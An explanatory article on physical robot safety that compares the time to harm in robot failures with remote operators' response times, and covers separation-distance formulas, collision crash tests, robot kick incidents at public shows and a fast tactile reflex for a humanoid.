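# Robot failures that unfold too fast for a remote human to prevent

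## Time to harm and the time a remote human needs

A remote fallback is a person who, from a distance, advises, stops or takes over a robot when its autonomy fails. Some companies that run robots or driverless vehicles employ such people in control rooms. This arrangement suits failures that unfold slowly, but a robot can also strike a hand or drop a load before the operator's screen shows it happening, and then even a skilled operator cannot prevent the harm.

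A humanoid robot carrying boxes in a warehouse can fail too fast for a remote human to step in, or in a way that leaves plenty of time. If it treads on a loose strap and loses its balance, it may be on the floor about a second later, along with the box, and perhaps on top of a worker who was walking beside it. If the same robot comes to an aisle blocked by a pallet and finds no route, it stands still. The work falls behind, but nothing else gets worse. Someone in another city can see the pallet through the cameras and send the robot round by the next aisle, and it hardly matters whether that takes ten seconds or three minutes.

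Time to harm is the time from the first detectable sign of a failure to when it injures someone or causes damage. Response time is the total time a safeguard needs to sense the failure, decide, send a command and have the robot carry it out. A safeguard can prevent a harm only if its response time is shorter than the time to harm. Both times are measured from the first detectable sign, so a sensor that detects the failure late leaves less time for the remaining steps.

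*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (Helander, Karwan and Etherton, 1987) applied a version of this test to factory workers. It considered a person standing at distance *d* from an arm that unexpectedly moves towards them at speed *v*. The arm reaches the person after *d*/*v*, and before then they must perceive the movement, decide that it is dangerous and get a hand to the stop button. The paper's response time ends when the hand reaches the button, whereas response time as defined above also includes the time the robot takes to stop. An arm moving at 25 cm/s, the top "slow speed" in the American robot safety standard of the day, takes two seconds to cover half a metre. At 75 cm/s and a distance of 20 cm, the worker has 0.27 seconds.

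Passing the test does not guarantee safety. Helander and colleagues described a second route to injury, in which the person sees the movement in time but mistakes it for a normal one and does not press the button. Stopping the robot quickly can also be wrong, because a humanoid that loses motor power while standing may fall over.

### From the camera to the stop button

For a remote human to intervene, the camera image must reach the screen, the person must notice the failure and decide what to do, the command must travel back, and the robot must stop.

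The most careful measurements of the first step come from remotely driven cars, which use much the same chain of camera, video compression, mobile network and monitor as a remotely supervised robot would. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025) filmed a running clock through the car's camera and found that the operator's picture was 202 ms old on average. Individual readings ran from 150 to over 300 ms, and the method was accurate only to about 50 ms. The same Luxembourg laboratory later used a light in front of the camera and a light sensor on the monitor. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026) report the results in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, with medians of 190 ms over 5G and 202 ms over 4G. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports delays mostly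 between 150 and 160 ms at a different test site, and estimates that 5G would add 18 to 20 ms. For ordinary equipment, 150 to 300 ms seems a fair range.

Better networks would shorten the delay only slightly. Provost and colleagues attribute about 120 ms of the video delay to the camera and about 15 ms to the network.

A remote operator must then notice the failure, mostly by sight. *Smart Sensing and Adaptive Reasoning for Enabling Industrial Robots* lists average reaction times to a simple signal of about 250 ms for sight, 170 ms for sound and 150 ms for touch. Helander and colleagues cited a typical range of 50 to 200 ms for perception alone, taken from earlier psychology, but they doubted that experiments could cleanly separate perceiving from deciding, so they timed the whole human response, including the button press. Nine men watched an arm repeat the same movement and hit a palm button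 whenever it ran past its target. They took about 400 ms when the arm moved at 15 cm/s and about 250 ms at 45 cm/s, because the faster overrun was easier to see. At the higher speed, the arm still travelled further before it stopped, 10.9 cm compared with 6 cm.

These numbers were recorded under favourable conditions. The men had practised, they knew an overrun was coming, and watching for it was their only task. Helander and colleagues cite an earlier Japanese experiment in which people pressed a button to raise a robot and it came towards them instead. They took 0.53 seconds on average to hit stop. A slow response, two standard deviations above the average, took 1.42 seconds, and that figure matters more than the average for a safety calculation.

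Very little of this delay is hand movement. Most of it, and most of its variation, comes from noticing the problem and deciding what to do. *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants* (Collins, 1989) measured the time from when the hand left its resting place to when the button went down. The averages for different button sizes and positions ranged from 0.11 to 0.17 seconds, so a bigger or better placed button saves a few hundredths of a second.

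The decision to stop a robot also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Helander and colleagues described the person watching as having a threshold for how suspicious a movement must look before they stop the robot. A worker under pressure to keep the line moving sets the threshold higher and misses more real faults. A remote operator whose needless stops interrupt a warehouse would presumably face the same pressure. Divided attention adds to the problem. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways to guide automated vehicles remotely past road works. Operators who had four requests at once left vehicles unattended longest, and they differed widely from one another.

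A command usually travels back to the robot quickly. Testouri and colleagues measured 47 ms for a command to reach the car and a reply to return, with occasional peaks of 80 or 120 ms. Provost and colleagues put the one-way network delay at about 10 ms. Reading the steering wheel and processing the command added perhaps 25 ms, and the car's steering then took roughly 270 ms to respond.

Humanoids can respond faster than that. Several research groups have timed the interval between an operator's movement and the robot's copy of it, which covers sensing the operator, sending the command and starting the motors:

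- *ExtremControl* (2026) gives 54 to 64 ms, of which 46 ms is the joints catching up with their targets.
- The control paths in *Teleopit* (2026) took about 50 to 150 ms over Wi-Fi.
- Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HuMiT*, compared four systems and found 65 to 245 ms.
- *MIRROR* (2026) gives about 170 to 250 ms, against 340 to 373 ms for two earlier camera-based systems.

None of these figures includes the time video takes to travel back to the operator. Cao and colleagues filmed the operator and the robot side by side in one camera frame, so their 65 ms figure applies to a good local link and cannot be used as the response time of someone in another city.

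Robots can also take much longer to stop than to start moving. For the RO1, an industrial robot arm, the Standard Bots manual lists a worst-case stopping time of 600 ms with a wired emergency stop, including at most 50 ms to detect the signal. For an emergency stop pressed on a tablet or in a browser, the worst case is 1,600 ms, including up to 1,000 ms for detection. The manual notes that the tablet and browser figures depend on network delay, so a bad connection could presumably make them worse. At the arm's default speed limit of 0.75 m/s, the tool could travel up to 45 cm during the wired stop and up to 1.2 m during a tablet or browser stop. These times are measured from when somebody presses the button, so they exclude the time that person needs to notice the problem and decide to stop the arm.

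Adding the steps together gives only a rough estimate, because the figures come from different machines. With the quickest value at each step (150 ms for video, 250 ms for the person, and 54 ms for a humanoid to receive the command and begin to move), the robot starts to react after about 0.45 seconds. If it then needs the RO1's full 600 ms to stop, the total is about one second. In a slow but ordinary case, with 300 ms of video delay, a person who takes 1.42 seconds, and a stop pressed on a tablet, the total is 3.3 seconds.

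Kim, Hernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Teleoperator-Robot-Human Interaction in Manufacturing*, interviewed thirteen people from robot makers, manufacturers and related fields. One thought that a remote operator in full control could stop a faulty robot sooner than an on-site worker who was still working out how to stop it. That is plausible if the worker does not know the machine. Other interviewees worried about network delay, lost video and on-site workers overestimating how much of the scene the operator can see. Even if the remote operator is faster, neither person could prevent a harm that occurs within a third of a second.

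### Taking over takes longer than stopping

A remote operator needs one judgement and one movement to press stop, but to take over control they must understand where the robot is, what it was doing and what is near it, and then steer it through a series of corrections.

*A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) draws on interviews with experts to describe the usual teleoperation sequence for automated vehicles. The vehicle alerts the operator while it is already carrying out a manoeuvre to reduce the risk. The operator connects, assesses the scene, and takes over once the vehicle has reached a safe state, typically a standstill, so the sequence does not rely on the operator to control the vehicle during the urgent part.

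Most measurements of takeover time concern drivers sitting in the car. Across the studies in the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. The UK government's *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* cites response times of 3 to 20 seconds. A driver in the car has felt it move and can look out of the window, whereas a remote operator may be seeing the place for the first time, through a camera. These figures therefore probably underestimate the time a remote operator needs.

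Delay also impairs controlling a robot more than stopping it, because the delay recurs with every correction. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026), operators took about 13 seconds to steer a simulated robot hand to a target 2 cm across. An extra 200 ms of delay doubled that to 26 seconds, and an extra 800 ms raised it to about 62. The operators overshot, waited for the picture to catch up, and then corrected.

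### Protections on the robot, and four bands of time

The alternative to a remote human is an onboard safety function, which runs on the robot and needs no network link or human. The RO1's collision safety function compares the current in each joint motor with what the movement should require, reads an accelerometer in each joint, and stops the arm if either shows a shock.

Such functions work alongside the robot's policy, the learned program that turns its sensor readings into movements. In the humanoid that Cao and colleagues used, the policy receives the joint positions and speeds, the robot's rate of turn, the direction of gravity and the movement the operator wants. It outputs a target position for each joint, and a simpler controller below it works out the motor forces. The policy in *ExtremControl* does this 50 times a second, so up to 20 ms can pass before it takes account of a new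 event. A reflex, a fast automatic reaction that a sensor triggers directly, can start before the policy next runs. Many robots also have a safety controller, a dedicated computer that can stop or limit the robot independently of the main control software. This independence matters because a policy that has gone wrong can't be relied on to decide correctly whether the robot should stop.

These speeds suggest four rough bands.

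| Time to harm | Example | What can act in time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 ms | The force peak when a rigid arm strikes bone | Padding, low weight and speed limits that are already in place; at best, a very fast reflex |
| 20 to 500 ms | An arm moving at 75 cm/s, 20 cm from a worker's hand (0.27 s) | Reflexes, the policy or the safety controller, if the robot can brake quickly enough |
| Half a second to several seconds | An arm moving at 25 cm/s, half a metre from a worker (2 s) | Onboard safety functions; sometimes a remote stop, if the operator is already watching and the link is good |
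| Longer | A humanoid standing before a blocked aisle | A remote human, who has time to advise or take over |

The 20 ms boundary is one step of a policy that runs 50 times a second. The 500 ms boundary is just above the fastest remote response that the measurements support. A cautious designer would set it higher, because the slow case was more than three seconds.

Even an onboard protection can act too late. In the second row, the worker has 0.27 seconds, so an arm that needs the RO1's worst-case 600 ms to stop will hit the hand even if its sensors detect the danger at once. At 75 cm/s, the arm might have to begin stopping 45 cm from the hand. If it can't, it has to be moving more slowly before anything goes wrong.

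## Collisions at close range before contact is made

A robot arm that needs 45 cm to stop can still hit a hand 50 cm away if the hand moves toward it, so the robot needs room for people's movement as well as its own. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before it and an approaching person meet. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that share a workspace with people, lists a method called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot continuously measures the gap and slows down or stops once it shrinks to that distance.

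### The protective distance, term by term

*LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, which deals with a robot arm and a laser sensor that measures distances (a lidar), gives the specification's formula and a simplified version. In words, the simplified version is:

protective distance = human speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot speed × reaction time + braking distance + margins for reach and measurement error

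Reaction time here is the time between a person coming too close and the robot starting to brake. Stopping time is the time from then until the robot stops moving. Response time is the sum of the two.

The human term covers the whole response time, because the person keeps walking until the robot has stopped. ISO 13855, a standard for positioning safety devices, uses a speed of 1.6 m/s for someone more than half a metre away and 2.0 m/s for anyone closer, presumably because a reaching hand is faster than a walking body. The robot travels at full speed during its reaction time and then brakes. If it brakes steadily, it averages half its starting speed, so the braking distance is half its starting speed times the stopping time.

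The reach margin allows for an arm or hand that gets past the sensor before the sensor detects it. For a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when something interrupts it, ISO 13855 sets this margin at 8 × (*d* − 14) millimetres, where *d* is the size of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. A curtain that detects anything thicker than 30 mm needs a margin of 128 mm. The measurement margin covers errors in locating the robot and the person. The error for the robot is typically 0.1 mm, small enough to ignore. The error for the person is larger, especially if the scanner has low resolution or the software divides space into coarse blocks.

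Suppose a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1 m/s approach each other, and the robot takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop once it starts braking. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the person covers 0.64 m before the robot stops, and the robot covers 0.1 m before braking and 0.15 m during it. The total is about 0.9 m, excluding any safety margin. With a reaction time of one second, the person covers 2.08 m and the robot 1.15 m, for a total of about 3.2 m. Each additional 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 m.

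The table also includes the fastest and slowest remote responses calculated earlier, 0.45 and 2.72 seconds, which exclude the robot's braking time.

| Reaction time | Distance the person walks before the robot starts braking | Protective distance before margins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s, onboard | 0.16 m | 0.9 m |
| 0.45 s, fastest remote | 0.72 m | 1.8 m |
| 1 s, remote | 1.6 m | 3.2 m |
| 2.72 s, slow remote | 4.4 m | 7.7 m |

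An adult's arm is roughly 0.7 m long. A person who starts at that range and walks forward reaches the robot before it begins to brake, even with the fastest remote response, so no robot speed, however low, satisfies the formula there. Slowing the robot also has limited benefit at longer range. At 25 cm/s, with the same braking force, the one-second case still needs about 2 m, because the person's walking makes up most of the distance.

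The formula is deliberately pessimistic, and the person may be standing still, in which case only the robot's movement counts. At 1 m/s, the robot travels 1.15 m before stopping if the operator takes one second to react, and 0.6 m with the fastest remote reaction. Even the shorter distance leaves only 10 cm at arm's length to cover every margin, and it requires an operator who was already looking at the right spot. A remote human therefore cannot be relied on to protect people within arm's reach of a robot moving at ordinary speed.

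### Where an onboard system loses time

A robot's sensors can take up the whole tenth of a second it has to react, before any software has run. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second may need 33 ms to capture someone who has just stepped into view, and a lidar that turns ten times a second may need 100 ms to sweep the same direction again. The camera's own processing can cause a longer delay. A robot that detected people with a camera like the one in the remote driving tests would lose about 120 ms, even without a network.

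The software must then find the person in the data. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a test system from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Laser scanners measured the position and speed of anything moving near the robot. The system combined these measurements with the robot's reported position and speed, then sent a stop or restart command according to the minimum distance. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses learned detectors to locate people in the shared workspace, which allows the robot to change speed instead of only stopping. Factories usually set one speed low enough for the most dangerous collision possible at a workplace, so the robot works slowly even when nobody is near. If the system can locate people, the robot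 can run faster while they are far away.

Once a sensor detects a hazard, its signal has to reach the part of the robot that can stop it. Rinaldi, Menolotto and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing latency cascades*, timed this path from an AI vision sensor through a typical industrial network to the device that triggers the safety stop. They tested it with 23 people under different lighting and broke the delay down by subsystem. Designers need that breakdown because a fast detector is of limited use if the network is slow.

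Braking can take longer than all of this. In the RO1 arm's worst-case wired stop, it accounts for about 550 of the 600 ms. If a sensor that takes 100 ms to detect a person triggers that stop while the arm is moving at 0.75 m/s, the protective distance is about 1.4 m before margins. Halving the sensor's delay would shorten that distance by 12 cm, and halving the braking time would shorten it by 54 cm. For a machine like this, better brakes or a lower speed would reduce it more than a faster sensor would.

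### Guarded motion with a remote driver

A remote operator can steer a robot that avoids collisions on its own. Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, set up a mobile robot to work this way and named the arrangement guarded motion. The robot limits how far it will follow the operator's commands.

According to INL, the software combines data from scanning lasers, infrared, sonar, touch, inertial and tilt sensors to work out how freely the robot can move in each direction. Many times a second, it also calculates an "event horizon", the last moment at which the robot can still avoid a collision at its current speed. The robot slows smoothly as space gets tighter. If it has to stop, it stops at the same distance from the obstacle whatever its speed was, because the horizon moves outwards when the robot goes faster.

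The robot in the earlier example, moving at 1 m/s with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking distance of 0.15 m, must act when an obstacle is 25 cm away, plus whatever clearance it is to keep. At half the speed, with the same braking force, it can wait until the obstacle is about 9 cm away, plus the same clearance. A heavier robot with weaker brakes needs a different braking figure, but the rest of the method stays the same, which INL notes as an advantage when moving the software from one robot to another.

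Because the robot detects obstacles and stops on its own, the video delay doesn't affect whether it collides. An operator whose picture is 300 ms old may steer at a wall, but the robot has already detected it and stops. INL's studies with novice and experienced operators found that this predictable stopping made them trust the robot more and use it better. The robot also monitors its battery and the reliability of its sensors. If the laser data become invalid and only sonar remains, the software can cap the robot's speed.

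INL presents the benefit of guarded motion mainly as freedom to drive without fear of harming the robot. Protecting people requires a larger distance because they may be moving towards the robot. The 25 cm that is enough for a wall becomes 89 cm for someone approaching at 1.6 m/s. Guarded motion could use the larger figure, but the robot would then have to drive more slowly around people.

### The kick in Urumqi

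On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at the botanical garden in Urumqi, in China's Xinjiang region, kicked a boy in the stomach. In a widely shared video, the boy doubles over. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) cites a Shanghai Daily report that he was not seriously hurt. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* lists the robot as likely a G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, and the cause of the kick as not established. The G1 weighs a little over 30 kg.

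The order of events is fairly clear, but the timing is not. Kowal (2026) reports in *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* that the robot was running a pre-programmed routine and the boy was within its range at the wrong moment. Citing the news agency Yonhap, Lim (2026) writes in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that the boy leaned in close and the robot's foot struck him during a spinning kick. The Blaze's *Viral robot kung-fu kicks small child, drawing mom's ire* (2026) puts the kick seven seconds into the routine, which may only mean seven seconds into the clip. The robot then backed away slowly, which The Blaze took as a sign that somebody was controlling it.

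There is less evidence about how the robot was supervised. RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) reports the parents' complaint that staff were operating the robot and that it was not autonomous. RT is a Russian state broadcaster, and its only source for this claim is the parents. The claim is compatible with Kowal's account, since a staff member could have started a stored routine with a hand-held controller. It is unclear who held the controller, whether that person was watching the boy and how quickly they could have stopped the robot. The mother also complained that staff were slow to respond, but she was referring to what they did after the kick. A subheading in Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026) cites unnamed engineers as saying that the robot worked "as intended", but the article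 gives no evidence for this.

Whether a person could have stopped the robot in time depends on when the boy came within range. If he leaned in after the kick had started, as Lim's account suggests, it was almost certainly too late. A foot moving at an assumed 3 m/s covers a metre in a third of a second, and at half that speed it takes two thirds. The surprised people in the Japanese experiment took about half a second to hit a stop button. With another 0.3 seconds for the robot to stop, even an operator standing beside it would have been too late, and an operator watching by video would have been later still. The kick was also part of the show, so the robot's movement would not have looked wrong, and the operator would have had to be watching the boy to see the danger.

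If he was already standing within range before the kick began, an operator who knew the routine may have had several seconds to pause it, without needing fast reflexes. The setting makes it plausible that he was. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report by 中国新闻周刊 (China Newsweek), describes many children watching at close range, with no solid barrier.

An onboard detector that reacted during the kick would have helped only if the crowd had been further back. At 3 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.3 seconds, the formula requires about 1.4 m of clear space beyond the foot. A detector that enforced this distance beforehand would have prevented the kick from starting with children so close. Once the robot was spinning on one leg, an abrupt stop might have made it fall among them.

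An earlier accident shows that having a person at the controls may add little protection. In November 2025 a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, in central China. The Nanjing news outlet 紫牛新闻, in *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), relays the mother's description of the surveillance footage. Under a staff member's control, the robot approached the children, took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun. The girl had not moved. She lost one tooth at once and three more later, and needed stitches. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly. He was in the room, with no video delay, and by that account his command caused the injury.

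A robot can also hit someone when a person directly controls its every movement. OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, describes a G1 that kicked an engineer while copying a person's movements. Such a robot reproduces a kick even if someone is standing in front of it, unless separate software checks the space first.

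The simplest protection at shows like these is a barrier at the right distance, because it doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time. After the Urumqi kick, commentators quoted in TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) called for buffer zones. A manager at another amusement park told the Chinese magazine that his staff ban large, fast movements while children interact with a robot, and clear the crowd before any big move. Each show there has an operator and a second person responsible for safety. He added that the industry has no common standard and that all these measures depend on the venue's goodwill.

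### Blind corners and people who start too close

The protective distance is useful only if the robot detects a person when they cross it. Lasers and cameras need a clear line of sight, so a shelf, a pallet, another worker or the robot's own arm can hide someone. A scanner that sweeps a single plane at shin height detects a leg but misses a hand reaching over that plane, so the protective distance has to include a margin for reach.

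If a person steps out from a blind corner 0.6 m from a robot's path, walking at 1.6 m/s towards the robot as it moves at 1 m/s, the two meet after 0.23 seconds. The robot needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop, so it cannot stop in time even if it detects the person the instant they appear. It must therefore assume that someone may step out at any moment, and slow to about 0.65 m/s before it reaches the corner.

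A robot that applied that rule everywhere would move very slowly in a crowded warehouse. *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking for Robot Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues, 2012) describes work on this problem at NIST. The team adapted a system that tracks people with several laser scanners, adding monitoring of occlusion, the blocking of a sensor's view. Scanners in different places reduce the hidden area, since an object that blocks one may not block another. Reducing the hidden area is easier around a fixed arm than on a humanoid, which carries its sensors with it, so its blind spots change as it moves.

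A camera-based detector can also miss a person in unobstructed view because of poor light or an unusual posture, and no protective distance compensates for that. INL's approach of lowering the speed when a sensor becomes unreliable helps only if the robot detects the sensor failure, which it may not do when the detector reports an empty floor with high confidence. Whether learned detectors can meet the standards for safety equipment is a separate question.

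People who work with a robot often start inside the protective distance. Someone handing it a box or standing beside it when it powers up is already closer than 0.9 m, so a robot that follows the formula must move slower than 1 m/s. With the same brakes, a 0.1 second reaction time and the 2.0 m/s hand speed that ISO 13855 assumes at close range, the speed limit before margins is about 0.4 m/s at a gap of 50 cm and 0.14 m/s at 30 cm. At 20 cm it is zero, because the hand can cover the whole gap before the robot begins to react. A robot that has to keep working at that range must limit its force as well as its speed, so that contact does not injure anyone.

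## What can still be done once a robot has hit someone

A collision between a robot and a person has two stages. In the first few milliseconds, the speed and mass of the two bodies determine the force, and the robot's software can do almost nothing about it. The second stage occurs if the robot keeps pushing, and its motors and software then determine what happens. *Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, argues that only a lighter or softer robot, or a lower speed before impact, reduces the force of the first stage, while a fast reaction can reduce the force of the second. The paper attributes most real injuries, and deaths in particular, to the second stage.

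### The German crash tests

Much of the evidence comes from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), whose engineers took a robot arm to the German Automobile Club's crash-test centre. *Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2007) examined unexpected frontal blows without sharp edges. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (2009), by the same three engineers, describes the set-up. A 14 kg arm carrying a 1 kg striking piece at its tip hit a standard car-crash dummy at speeds from 0.2 to 2 m/s, while the test equipment took 20,000 readings a second.

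Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger concluded in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that no method of detecting contact is fast enough to soften a hard, fast impact. When a robot arm hit a dummy's head at 2 m/s, the force rose and fell within 6 to 10 ms. Across the team's papers, the range for hard blows to the head is 4 to 10 ms. The arm's controller ran once every millisecond, so it could register such a blow, but there was no time to reverse the motors and take the energy out of the moving arm. Making the joints springier than they already were did not help either, but a soft cover did. Speed affected the severity of injury more than anything else.

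The standard head injury score was designed for car crashes and is a poor guide to broken bones. The team repeated the head tests with three industrial robots, the largest weighing 2,350 kg, and found that the score stopped rising once a robot was heavy enough, because a head is so light by comparison that extra robot mass hardly changes how quickly the head accelerates. Even at 3.7 m/s, the largest robot's score corresponded to just a 3.6% chance of serious injury. But the measured forces were close to those that fracture the face, and simulations suggested that a heavy robot moving at only 0.5 to 1 m/s could break most facial bones.

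A robot has more time to react when it hits a softer part of the body. In *Collision Detection and Reaction*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues had a robot arm strike the chest and outstretched arm of a person who stood relaxed and could not see it coming. The software calculated the torque each joint should need and registered a collision if the measured torque differed by more than 10% of the joint's maximum. A lower threshold would detect contact sooner, but errors in the calculation would cause false alarms. Filtering out slow changes let the team halve the threshold.

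When the robot hit the chest at 0.7 m/s, it detected the contact after about 14 ms. The force stayed below about 75 N and fell to zero in under 100 ms. Without a reaction, it would have passed 150 N, the limit in the industrial robot standard of the time. The reaction helped less when the robot struck the outstretched arm at 1.5 m/s. The first short spike of force was the same with or without it. Afterwards, the force dropped to zero if the robot reacted, and otherwise climbed until a separate overload protection stopped the robot.

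The team also compared reactions by driving the arm into a sprung sled that imitated a human arm. The robot could stop, move away from the push, or go limp, with its motors holding up only its own weight. None of these lowered the first peak in force, which was over in less than 25 ms. Stopping or moving away ended the push soonest, but the sled then sprang back and struck the robot again. A limp robot took up to 400 ms to lose contact but separated more gently. The team recommended moving away first and then going limp.

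### A speed limit set in advance

If the robot can't soften the first peak in force after contact, it has to approach slowly enough for that peak to be tolerable. The formula for the permitted speed in ISO/TS 15066 treats the robot and the body part as two masses connected by a spring, which represents the soft tissue. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the formula step by step.

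A robot of mass *m*<sub>R</sub> moves at speed *v* towards a body part of mass *m*<sub>H</sub> that is at rest. Both are effective masses, meaning the inertia felt at the point of contact, which for a robot arm depends on its posture. The tissue compresses until the two move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that shared speed is *m*<sub>R</sub>*v* / (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>), and the kinetic energy lost by then is ½*mv*², where

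*m* = *m*<sub>R</sub>*m*<sub>H</sub> / (*m*<sub>R</sub> + *m*<sub>H</sub>)

is the combined effective mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two. The lost energy is now in the compressed tissue. A spring of stiffness *k* that pushes back with force *F* holds *F*²/2*k*. Setting the two energies equal and solving for speed gives

*v* = *F* / √(*mk*)

where *F* is the permitted force. The force peaks a quarter of the way through what would be a full oscillation of the spring, after (π/2)√(*m*/*k*).

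For a hand, ISO/TS 15066 gives a stiffness of 75 N/mm and an effective mass of 0.6 kg. It permits a force of 140 N in sustained contact and 280 N in a brief blow. With a robot of 5 kg, the reduced mass of the robot and hand is 0.54 kg, and the speed limit is about 1.4 m/s. At that speed the tissue compresses by 3.7 mm and the force peaks after about 4 ms. The time to the peak does not depend on speed, so a slower robot hits less hard but leaves no more time to react.

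The speed in the formula is the relative speed of robot and hand. If a hand reaching out at 2.0 m/s, the speed given in ISO 13855, hit the same robot at rest, the force on it would be about 400 N. Zanella and colleagues ask how a stationary robot could remain safe if someone runs into it. The formula provides no answer, and only padding would help.

Their results allow a partial check of the hand figures. For an arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg, they imply a limit of about 2.0 m/s for a brief blow to the hand, compared with 1.4 m/s here. The ratio of their free-hand limit to their trapped-hand limit depends only on the masses and the doubling of the force, and it fits a hand of 0.6 kg, so the disagreement must come from the force or the stiffness. If they used a stiffness of 75 N/mm, their permitted force was about 400 N. They may have calculated it by multiplying a pressure limit by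 a contact area. The paper describes this method but doesn't list its values for the hand. Until that is settled, 1.4 m/s is the more cautious figure.

The force limits come mainly from a University of Mainz study, in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The limits are cautious because they mark the start of pain, well short of injury. They describe slow pressure, and the specification doubles them for blows shorter than half a second, except on the face and skull, where it allows no increase.

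Zanella and colleagues criticise several of the assumptions built on these data:

- The tabulated forces usually assume a contact area of 1 cm² or less. Twice the area would permit twice the speed, while a sharp tool in the robot's hand would require a lower one.
- The specification estimates a robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus its load. This is often too high, which slows the robot needlessly, but in some postures it is too low and the resulting speed limit is unsafe.
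- The usual derivation assumes that the collision absorbs all the energy lost. They show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the tissue is already at its greatest compression before any rebound begins.

If a robot can't detect which part of the body it might hit, its speed limit has to be set for a hit to the face. For the arm in one study, that lowers the limit to 0.15 m/s, or 0.10 m/s if the person could also be trapped. At these speeds, the arm takes five to seven seconds to move 70 cm, which may be why designers are tempted to assume it will hit a less sensitive part of the body. The 2025 revision of the industrial robot standard kept the force limits unchanged.

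### A reflex within ten milliseconds

In *ReflexArc*, Wang, Li and colleagues (November 2026) reported a humanoid that did reduce the first peak. They dressed a Unitree G1, the model probably involved in the Urumqi kick, in a suit with pressure-sensitive patches on its wrists, elbows, knees, chest, back and feet. Each patch has 128 sensing points and sends readings 300 times a second.

A dangerous contact becomes obvious only after two or three readings, which can take up to 10 ms. The software therefore has to decide on the first reading, when the pressure is still faint and the robot's own movement may be shaking the fabric. Vibration spreads across the patch, so the software looks for a compact group of neighbouring points whose pressure rises together. Each point also has its own threshold, based on how noisy it is during normal movement. Within 5 ms of contact, the software has worked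 out where the robot was hit and which way to withdraw.

A second program then calculates a new pose for the whole body in under 4 ms. Pulling a hand straight back could topple a humanoid, because its policy does not start to correct its balance until about 20 ms after contact. So the program favours poses that withdraw the point of contact without shifting the robot's weight far sideways. The command reaches the motors within 10 ms of contact.

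Developers train control policies like this one to resist shoves and return to the planned movement, so the policy treated the withdrawal as an error and corrected it. Wang and colleagues hid the reflex from the policy by subtracting the withdrawal from the joint positions it receives and adding the withdrawal back to its commands. They also triggered reflexes during training and rewarded the policy for behaving as it would have without them. Without this concealment, the robot held its struck part only 6.7 cm away from the contact on average, compared with 11.1 cm in the full system.

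To measure the benefit of a faster reflex, researchers had the robot swing its arm down onto a box fitted with a pressure patch, once with the normal reflex and once with the reflex delayed by 20 ms. The delay represents the time spent waiting for the policy's next step.

| | Reflex straight to the motors | Same reflex, 20 ms later |
|---|---|---|
| First force peak | 14.25 N | 21.64 N |
| Contact impulse (force added up over time) | 0.1225 N s | 0.2632 N s |

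The delay multiplied the impulse by 2.15, and removing the delay cut the first peak by about a third. A camera filming a marker next to the contact point confirmed the difference in timing.

This result differs from the German tests because the two teams measured different kinds of blow. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work, including the German team's, showing that a soft layer can delay the first peak to a few tens of milliseconds after contact. A command that arrives 10 ms after contact is then early enough to matter. In the hand example, where the robot has no soft layer, the force peaks after 4 ms, so the same command would come too late.

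The formula also shows how much protection softness provides. Suppose a cover delays the peak to 30 ms when the 5 kg robot hits the hand at 1.4 m/s. The cover and hand together would need a stiffness of about 1.5 N/mm, a fiftieth of the hand's own. The cover would compress by almost 3 cm, and the peak force would fall from 280 N to about 40 N before any reflex had acted. A reflex could then reduce the remaining force. Real foam stiffens as it flattens, so the actual reduction would be smaller, but a designer choosing between padding and a faster reflex should start with the padding.

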